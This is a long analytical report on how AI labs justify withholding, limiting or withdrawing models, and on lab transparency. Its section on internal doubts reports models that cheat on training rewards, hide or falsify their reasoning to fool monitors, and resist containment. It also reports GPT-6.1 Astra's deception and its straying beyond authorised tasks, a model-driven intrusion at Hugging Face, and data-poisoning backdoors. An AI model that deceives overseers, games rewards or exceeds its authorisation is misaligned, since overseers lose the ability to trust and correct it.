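The timing of a later release could help outsiders judge the lab's reason. A lab that lacks chips but doesn't care about misuse will release its model once it has the chips, even if the safeguards aren't ready, while a careful lab will wait for the safeguards even if it already has the chips. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June with safeguards. That fits Anthropic's stated reason, but more computing power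 may have become available in the same two months, and outsiders could not see whether it had.

Announcing the danger may itself have hurt the lab. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses a mathematical model of two competing labs. One lab has verified evidence that its model is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning lets defenders prepare, but the rival also takes it as a sign of progress and may invest sooner. A more advanced lab loses more when its rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often.

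On this theory, Anthropic risked part of its lead by describing what Mythos Preview could do, which counts slightly in favour of its sincerity. The theory also implies that people shouldn't take a leading lab's silence as a sign that its models are safe. Ding found that if a government paid labs to report dangers, it would get more warnings, but each would be more likely to make the rival speed up. A confidential channel for some warnings could reduce that risk, but the public couldn't use those warnings to judge the lab. These results are theoretical, and nobody has yet compared them with what labs do.

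Mythos Preview posed a real danger, but Anthropic's decision to withhold it is weak evidence that safety was the motive. Anthropic gained a great deal of attention and may have given up few sales, so a lab indifferent to safety might well have withheld the model too.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The *Financial Times* reported that the UK's AISI had not received the model to test before release, though comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had declined to submit the model.

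Others offered their own explanations. British officials feared that American labs were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and might see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. The British government did not criticise Anthropic, and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier.

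None of this shows that Anthropic was hiding a danger. American testers had the model, and Anthropic had already restricted who could use it. But AISI has run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it could have compared Mythos 5.1 directly with earlier models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart.

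Anthropic says it restricts Mythos models because it worries that criminals will use them. A government testing body is among the users least likely to misuse them, so this worry can't explain why the company left it out. Something else must have mattered, such as politics, secrecy or a tight schedule.

The Next Web suggested that the next launch would show whether this was an exception or a policy. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, for the second time in a month in Anthropic's case. That looks more like a policy than an exception, though neither company had confirmed a policy.

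Since June, the American government had also helped decide who could use these models. It placed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Outsiders can't treat a government-ordered restriction as evidence of what the lab would have chosen.

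### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

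Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected scientists' comments for journalists on 29 September, and most approved of the halt. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release, but wanted independent oversight because outsiders could not determine how OpenAI had decided. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield saw the halt as one small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it peculiar to debate such an obvious decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

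Baronchelli's comparison supports withholding the model but makes that decision weaker evidence of OpenAI's motive. A carmaker that cared only about money would also keep an unsafe car off the road, because its customers would crash and sue. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults would have hurt the people who paid for it. Someone who asks an AI agent to tidy a folder does not want it to open their email and then give a false account of what it did. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, so another incident would have been especially embarrassing.

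Mythos Preview differed from GPT-6.1 Astra because it would have worked well for its buyers, including criminals, while other people suffered the harm. A lab indifferent to that harm would therefore have had less reason to withhold Mythos Preview than to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, if both would have been equally profitable.

OpenAI had one advantage over Anthropic in that it said its model had failed to meet its standards, while Anthropic did not claim that any existing rule required it to withhold Mythos Preview. But outsiders could not tell how badly OpenAI's model had failed. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation, and Baronchelli added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

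### Doubts inside the labs

A lab's employees can see test results and sales plans that outsiders can't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These people said that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. In internal tests, they said, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain.

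The sources gave two main reasons. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers also used to monitor models by reading the reasoning they wrote out before answering, but the most advanced models had begun to hide that reasoning or write a misleading version that would satisfy the people watching.

Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what a release could lead to feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

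The warnings are more credible because employees who own shares could lose money if their company stopped releasing models. Anthropic had gone public only five days before the article appeared. But a rumour that a company has models too powerful to release is also good advertising. Readers can't question anonymous sources, and the article doesn't give the number of employees who disagreed.

Some former employees have given up money to speak openly. OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Jacob Hilton signed to keep those shares, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety, gave them up to stay free to speak, Hetzner reported. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should never have existed. Kokotajlo's choice is a costly signal in Spence's sense, because somebody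 with nothing to say would have had no reason to give up the money. It shows that Kokotajlo was sincere, but not that the criticism was correct.

The debate inside the labs also shows that withholding a model is not always a sacrifice. Employees discussed keeping future models for internal use only. The company would lose the sales but could still use the model to write code, do research and build its successor. It could also win praise for the results. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

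Restricting a model to internal use doesn't remove all the danger, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab that withholds a model from the public but uses it heavily itself therefore prevents less harm, and sacrifices less, than one that also limits internal use. Its stated fear would be easier to believe if it restricted its own staff too. Anthropic did this briefly with Mythos Preview, when it spent 24 hours checking an early version before allowing widespread internal use in February. This was its first such check, but a one-day delay was a small sacrifice.

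### What would make a safety reason easier to check?

If a lab states beforehand what would make it withhold a model, it can't later invent a danger to suit its business. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses and reports its models' risks. But according to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from" that policy's requirements. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks, including those from chemical and biological weapons, remained low.

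If Anthropic's rules did not require it to withhold the model, they would not have stopped it from releasing the model either, though one could still admire the company for being more careful than its rules demanded. Suppose Anthropic had announced in January that it would withhold any model that completed AISI's 32-step attack more than twice in ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed it three times, so Anthropic would have had to withhold it. The promise would also have been a costly signal, because Anthropic could not have known in January how much profit it would later have to give up. A lab indifferent to safety would hesitate to make a promise that might stop it from releasing its best product.

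Independent tests can establish that a danger exists, provided the lab can't opt out of them. After the Mythos 5.1 dispute, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on labs volunteering "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make testing compulsory. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, both former OpenAI directors, took a similar view in *The Economist* in 2024, writing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

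If testing were compulsory, a lab could no longer show good faith by volunteering. But the public would get reliable information about the model, which is more useful than a sign of good faith to someone deciding whether to fear it.

AISI can test a model's hacking skills, but not what the lab loses by withholding it. An independent auditor could examine the lab's spare computing capacity and sales forecasts in confidence, then publish only a conclusion, for instance that the lab had enough chips to launch the model and expected to profit from it. That would have addressed the suspicion about Mythos Preview better than any statement from Anthropic. Companies already let auditors see confidential accounts, though a sales forecast for an unreleased model is easier to manipulate than a record of past sales.

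In April Anthropic wrote that before it released models like Mythos, it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky Claude Opus model. This told people what the release depended on, but not how well the safeguards had to work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, outsiders could see that the model had safeguards but had no stated target from April to compare them with.

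The same gap makes it hard to judge OpenAI's change of course in November, when it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, 2026). If OpenAI had published the scores that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach, anyone could have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra reached them or whether OpenAI had lowered the standard.

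## How do users react when a lab limits or withdraws a model?

Labs sell models that are limited on some subjects, and withdraw models that people rely on. Anthropic angered AI researchers with a hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI had faced a longer protest over GPT-4o, which it removed from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored, and retired in February 2026. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, its customers lost nothing they were already using.

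### Claude Fable 5's hidden limit

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview. It announced limits on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and app users saw a notice whenever the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The biology limit was especially broad. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate questions.

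Another limit applied to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic's system would make the answers less useful without telling the user. Willison (2026) reproduced the system card's original passage on this limit, which Anthropic has since rewritten. In that passage, Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

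Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole. It did not want to help other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally strong safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models.

Protests began on social media within hours of Claude Fable 5's launch. The critics included open-source researchers who had long disliked Anthropic's closed models, and AI safety experts who usually sided with the company, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

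On Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the limit visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On Thursday the company revised the system card. Anthropic kept the limit, but Opus 4.8 would now answer the affected requests in the app with a notice, while developers using the API would get a refusal and a reason for it.

Critics learned of the restriction from Fable's system card, though Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model's documentation had not disclosed it. They could learn from the card only that Fable would weaken some answers. A researcher who got a poor answer still couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened it.

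### Why hide a safeguard?

People who see a refusal can reword their request until it gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to recognise many versions of the same request, which takes time to get right. Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard can be narrower, because users don't know when they have triggered it. According to a company statement quoted by Willison, this meant Anthropic could release Fable sooner and interfere with fewer harmless requests. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned that the safeguard might catch more harmless requests by mistake.

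Suppose that 3 of every 10,000 requests concern frontier AI development. A narrow hidden safeguard might catch only those 3. A visible one, built to catch disguised requests too, might catch 20, of which 17 are harmless. These invented numbers show the choice Anthropic faced. The visible safeguard inconveniences more users, but they all know what has happened and can take their question to another model.

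A weakness of the argument is that users who don't know a safeguard has caught them can't report the mistake. Anthropic expected very few false positives, but its customers had no way to check. A rival lab that had read the system card would know to be suspicious and could compare Fable's answers with another model's, but a student who hadn't read it would trust a bad answer.

### What the critics objected to

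Many critics objected mainly to the concealment. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken research help without telling the user. Anthropic had broken the expectation, as Goldman summed it up, that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't.

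Researchers also complained that they could have paid for answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. The harm to their research might be greater than the money lost. A researcher who tests a new training method with Fable's help and gets poor results might abandon a good idea, or spend a week looking for a fault in their own code.

Other critics accused Anthropic of acting in its own interest. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who had once assessed OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI down, the leading lab should stop using the model for that research and let everyone else have it.

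Anthropic's stated reason, that it feared developers with weaker safeguards, partly answers Howard. But that answer depends on Anthropic's own safeguards being better, and Anthropic made that judgement itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company gave another reason after the protests began, which was to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

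A lab that didn't care about safety would also want to hinder its competitors, so the limit is poor evidence of a safety motive. Ball thought the episode greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety "to justify monopolistic behavior". Making the limit visible did not address this complaint.

Some commentators accepted the limit but objected to Anthropic concealing it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons were competitive. Mowshowitz called the concealment a serious mistake, which Anthropic fixed within 48 hours.

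The announced limits affected far more people than the hidden one, at just under 5% of sessions by Anthropic's estimate, compared with 0.03% of traffic. The two figures count different things, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. Users complained that the visible safeguards were too broad, but the outcry centred on the hidden limit, which suggests that secrecy mattered more than the amount of help people lost. But the hidden limit also affected AI researchers, who are unusually well placed to make a complaint heard.

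The Decoder reported that Microsoft limited its staff's use of Fable 5 for a different reason, Anthropic's disclosed policy of retaining user data. To run its new safeguards, Anthropic kept users' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it suspected a violation.

### Why the apology may not be enough

When a pharmacist apologises for misreading a prescription, which is a mistake of competence, the apology suggests that they will be more careful. An apology for secretly diluting a medicine, which shows a lack of integrity, confirms that they were willing to deceive a customer.

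Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested this difference in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, using two studies of how people respond to an accusation. Apologising repaired trust better when the accusation concerned competence, while denying responsibility worked better when it concerned integrity. Kurt Dirks, one of the four researchers, explained why in an article of the same title from his university, WashU. Once people blame a breach on someone's lack of integrity, they give the bad act more weight than any later show of repentance.

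Later work has mostly supported this. *Denial and Empathy*, a study of trust between employees, cites research in which trust fell further after breaches of integrity, and staying silent about such a breach also worked poorly. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi describe the same pattern in organisations, whose apologies restore less trust after a moral failure than after poor performance.

Anthropic's hidden limit was an integrity violation, which Fuoli and colleagues define as a deliberate abuse of trust for personal gain. They distinguish this from a competence violation, which people blame on a lack of skill. Nobody accused Anthropic of lacking skill. It chose not to tell users when it was weakening their answers, and its critics thought it stood to gain. The violation was milder than it would have been under a secret policy, because Anthropic had published the policy before anyone caught it.

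In its apology, Anthropic called the decision a "wrong tradeoff". This presented it as an error of judgement, which is closer to the kind of failure that apologies repair well. Anthropic couldn't have denied the policy, which was described in its own system card. The company changed the policy at once, and Rhodes and colleagues report that people find an apology more sincere when it comes with a change in procedure. But some developers had complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse. A second complaint of secrecy makes it harder to treat the first as an accident.

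Kim and colleagues studied how people judge a job candidate, whom an employer can turn down. A programmer who needs Fable for work may keep using it without forgiving Anthropic, so the study's results can't predict how many customers would leave.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed the old model from ChatGPT, then restored it after users protested. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

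*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined about 1,500 posts on X reacting to the first removal of GPT-4o. Some users had built the model into their work and found that they got less done without it. Others saw it as a companion and described grief and betrayal. Lai found that being forced to switch turned these private grievances into a protest about fairness and choice.

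Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest for longer. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which 6,270 accounts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it.

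| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with the model | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equal replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

A post could give two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The first row mainly measures trust in the model. People could feel safe talking to GPT-4o but still distrust OpenAI for taking it away.

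Wu also sorted the posts by what users demanded. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them. In 42%, they asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o. In only 3.5% did they ask for a way to preserve the model for the long term, such as publishing its weights.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the final retirement, but posts still peaked around that date, at a higher level than in August 2025. Notice alone did not satisfy these users. But the second removal, unlike the first, was permanent, and by then the protesters had a hashtag, petitions and six months of experience.

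These figures describe committed protesters, who posted about ten times each on average, not GPT-4o's users in general. The percentages are also rough. Wu checked the sorting of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, where a human reader and a group of language models agreed moderately well, but has not yet checked the sorting of demands.

### Anger on Reddit

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examines whether such reactions were unusual, using 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI from October 2022 to December 2025. A language model identified which AI models each post mentioned and labelled the post's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. These labels mostly matched those of human readers on a sample of 150 posts. The researchers then compared equal periods before and after 35 releases.

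| Release | What else users experienced | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o, then restored it | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | Complaints about GPT-5 faded | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4.1 | New weekly usage limits and a fault in the model | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | Complaints about Claude 4.1 faded | +4.0 | −7.7 |
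| DeepSeek R1 | Errors and outages as new users arrived | −8.1 | +16.0 |

After GPT-5's release, users posted more complaints about lost features, but also more complaints that the model performed worse. Some of the anger would therefore have arisen even if OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available from the start.

Claude 4.1 is the clearest case of anger at an announced limit. About two weeks before the release, Anthropic said it would cap subscribers' weekly use of Claude, and it imposed the cap about three weeks after the release. Before the release, users complained about the coming policy. Later they described Claude cutting them off in the middle of a task. The share of posts about prices and limits fell from 12.2% to 6.1%, while complaints about unmet expectations and inconsistent behaviour grew. Rahimzadeh and colleagues interpret this as the same grievance expressed differently, based on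 20 sampled posts for each theme.

A fault also made Claude 4.1 perform worse for a few days in late August 2025. Anthropic acknowledged it and then declared it fixed, but some users insisted it was still there. One wrote that Anthropic's denial was more worrying than the fault itself, which suggests that this user had come to question the company's integrity as well as its competence. Because the fault and the usage limits overlapped, the study can't show how much of the increase in negative posts each one caused.

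DeepSeek had published R1's weights, but many newcomers relied on the company's own service and got errors when it could not keep up with demand. The size of the change is uncertain because the forums had only 119 suitable posts about DeepSeek's models from before the release.

Anger at Anthropic on Reddit did not last. Positive posts about its models rose from roughly 20% in late 2023 to 35% in late 2025, and negative ones fell from 49% to 27%, despite the trouble over Claude 4.1. Part of the recovery may come from angry customers leaving the forums, since people who cancel a subscription have less reason to post. Reddit's users are also more technical than most people who use chatbots.

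### The limit, the secrecy or the loss?

Users objected to different things in each case. Fable 5's users objected mainly to the secrecy of its limit, although Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the limit altogether and Howard thought it restricted the wrong people. Anthropic had announced Claude's weekly caps, and users objected to the caps themselves. GPT-4o's users objected to losing a model they relied on and to having no say in the decision.

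Warning users about a limit or withdrawal seems to help most when they can act on it. An engineer who learns that Fable won't help design a chip can switch to another model right away. Someone who learns that GPT-4o will disappear in two weeks may find no replacement that feels the same, so all they gain from the warning is knowing the date. A lab that wants to keep users' trust should therefore always disclose a limit, but disclosure won't make up for withdrawing a model that people depend on.

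No published study appears to measure whether any of these decisions caused a lasting loss of trust. Wu's data end less than seven weeks after GPT-4o's retirement. Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured the tone of posts, which can improve while people remain wary of the company.

Fable 5 is particularly hard to study because the American government imposed export restrictions on 12 June, two days after the apology. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. A customer who left in June might have been angry about the hidden limit, the storage of prompts or the sudden shutdown, and researchers can't separate these reasons using payment data from those months. To isolate the effect of the hidden limit, they would have needed to survey the same customers about their trust in Anthropic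 before 9 June, again before the shutdown on 12 June, and several months later.

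## Are labs that release weights more transparent about everything else?

Claude Fable 5's users objected mainly to Anthropic hiding a limit from them. A lab can also release a model's weights but keep other information about it secret, such as what data the lab used and which safety tests it ran. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published three times since 2023, measures how much labs disclose about foundation models, which are large models that others build products on. In the latest edition, labs with open weights scored higher on average than closed ones, but three of the best-known open labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, finished in the bottom half.

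### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each is worth one point, so disclosing the amount of water used in training counts as much as disclosing the results of safety tests. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

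A company earns a point for disclosing information, regardless of its content, so a lab that publishes alarming test results earns the same point as one that publishes reassuring results.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model. The researchers collected public information on six others, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both champion open weights, declined to take part.

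| Company | Model scored | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
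| DeepSeek | R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

### Two companies raise the open labs' average

The five open labs average 50 points, and the eight closed labs average 35. The open labs' lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three open labs average 30, as do the closed labs if Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, is excluded. The median score is 32 for the open labs and 37 for the closed ones.

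The open labs also earn some of their points just by releasing weights. One indicator is whether the weights are public, and two more cover the model's size and design, which anyone can work out from the published files. Without those three points, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average about 27, slightly less than the closed labs' average excluding Writer.

A company's transparency seems to depend more on who its customers are than on its release policy. The index classes the three top scorers and Amazon as selling mainly to businesses. These four average 68, compared with 30 for the seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information than consumers do because they take on a model's risks when they build on it. A bank, for example, may need to know whether a model's maker trained it on pirated books.

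Companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, and the rest scored 25, partly because a company can disclose facts that outsiders could not have found. Thirteen companies are too few to separate these explanations. IBM, for example, publishes its weights, sells to businesses and wrote its own report, so its score could reflect any of the three.

### Open and closed labs keep different secrets

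The labs differ in what they disclose, which the total scores don't show. The table gives the points that six of the best-known labs earned on selected topics.

| Topic (points available) | DeepSeek | Meta | Alibaba | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and content of the training data (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing power (9) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Basic facts about the model (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
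| Risks (5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| How people use it (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

DeepSeek and OpenAI have similar total scores, but DeepSeek disclosed more about how it built its model and OpenAI disclosed more about the dangers. An engineer who wants to learn how a model was built would therefore find DeepSeek more transparent, while a hospital worried about harmful answers would learn more from OpenAI. Even the open labs published little about their training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned only one point for disclosing the data's size and content, and they earned it by giving the size.

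### Did labs become more secretive?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but for the 2025 edition Wan and colleagues changed or replaced all but nine of them and raised the standard for earning a point. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as just "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The 17-point drop from 2024 to 2025 therefore overstates how much labs' behaviour changed.

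Some companies did stop disclosing information. Meta released the weights of both Llama 2 and Llama 4 but published a technical report only for Llama 2, and its score fell from 60 to 31. The score of Mistral, a French lab, fell from 55 to 18. Its flagship was an open-weight model in 2024 but a closed one by 2025, and Mistral disclosed nothing about the closed model's data or computing power. Mistral had also stopped writing its own report, so closing the model may not explain the whole fall. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 over the same period, which shows that a company could still choose to disclose more.

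The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers a narrower subject, how 13 organisations publicly document their models' effects on society. It describes uneven progress and warns that labs increasingly share this information privately.

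### What can researchers do with weights?

A researcher who has a model's weights can keep that exact version, so a colleague can repeat an experiment on it years later. A psychologist who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT in January 2026 could not have repeated the test there in March, because OpenAI had retired the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of fully open models, points out that a lab can also change a closed model, or serve a different one from the one it advertises, without outsiders being able to tell for certain.

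Weights also let researchers look inside a model, for example to find which internal signals precede a refusal. Zingg and colleagues note that much of what researchers know about attacks on language models came from work on open-weight models and then proved useful for closed ones. Closed labs therefore benefit from research that their own release policies would have prevented.

Some researchers conclude that closed models are poorly suited to scientific research. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) cites work by La Malfa and colleagues, who argued that closed models are hard to test and that studies based on them are hard to replicate. If a lab alters its model after a study, a second team that gets a different result can't tell whether the cause is the alteration or a mistake by the first team.

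Open weights remove that problem but leave others:

- *Training data.* Anyone could download Llama 4's weights, but checking the allegation that it had trained on test answers would have required the data. None of the 13 companies in the index reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests.
- *Safety tests.* Outsiders can run new tests on a downloaded model, but they can't see which ones the lab ran or what it found. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.
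- *Actual use.* People run downloaded models on their own machines, where the lab can't count or observe them. Anthropic hosts Claude and could publish findings from a million conversations, whereas IBM reported that it lacked important information about how its customers use its models. On this subject, releasing weights can leave a lab with less to disclose.

### Could labs let researchers in without publishing the weights?

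A closed lab can give researchers free use of its model, let them examine the weights on its own computers, or show an auditor its training data under a confidentiality agreement. It could also keep an old version running for anyone who needs to repeat a study. Such access could reveal more than downloadable weights do, because most open-weight labs keep their training data secret.

Five companies in the index (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclosed that they give outside researchers credits to use their models. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone special access, and to roughly how many people.

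The larger weakness is that the lab chooses who gets access and can withdraw it. OpenAI's partners in the GPT-2 release needed its approval to publish. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours, which would protect outside evaluators from legal action or other retaliation for testing a model in good faith. This protection would make publishing an unwelcome result less risky, but it wouldn't help a student whose application the lab had rejected. Anyone with suitable hardware can examine published weights without applying for access.

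### What do users of a fully open model take on trust?

People often compare fully open models with open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Zingg and colleagues think this comparison is overstated. They ask what would happen if a model's maker were dishonest.

| | What users can check | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Its answers to their own questions and tests | That the lab serves the model it advertises, trained it safely, hid nothing harmful in it and won't change its behaviour later |
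| Fully open model | Its answers, weights, data and code, and parts of the training | That the weights came from the published data and code, and that the data hides nothing harmful |
| Open-source software | The code, and whether the finished program matches it | That reviewers were thorough, and that the tools and borrowed code are sound |

A programmer can rebuild a well-prepared open-source program from its code and compare the result bit by bit with the released copy, but nobody can do this with a large language model. Training involves some randomness, so a second run on the same data produces different weights, and few organisations could afford a second run anyway.

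The data is also too large to inspect closely. A dishonest lab might add a few documents that create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Its model could then write secure code for everyone except users who mention a certain bank. Even if someone found the documents, the lab could say it had collected them from the web without noticing.

Attested training may one day close part of this gap. The lab trains the model inside a protected area of a chip. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the training code and signs it, and the code records fingerprints of the data it used and the weights it produced. Users can then check that all three match the published files. They would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the lab. So far the method has worked only for small models and for small adjustments to existing ones. The method also favours openness,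 because the public can't compare fingerprints with files that the lab keeps secret.

Zingg and colleagues make a good case that a lab can't prove its honesty by making a model fully open. But most users have more ordinary worries, such as exaggerated test scores, which open data makes easier to catch. A dishonest lab that publishes everything must also fool the people who read its files, in addition to passing the same tests as a closed lab. A user therefore takes less on trust with a fully open model than with a closed one, though still much more than with well-reviewed software.

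Publishing everything creates risks beyond the loss of control that comes with releasing weights. Attackers can see which languages were rare in the training data, and models are worse at recognising harmful requests in those languages. Attackers who know how a lab filters web pages can write poisoned pages that pass the filter. Some attacks developed on an open model also work on closed ones.

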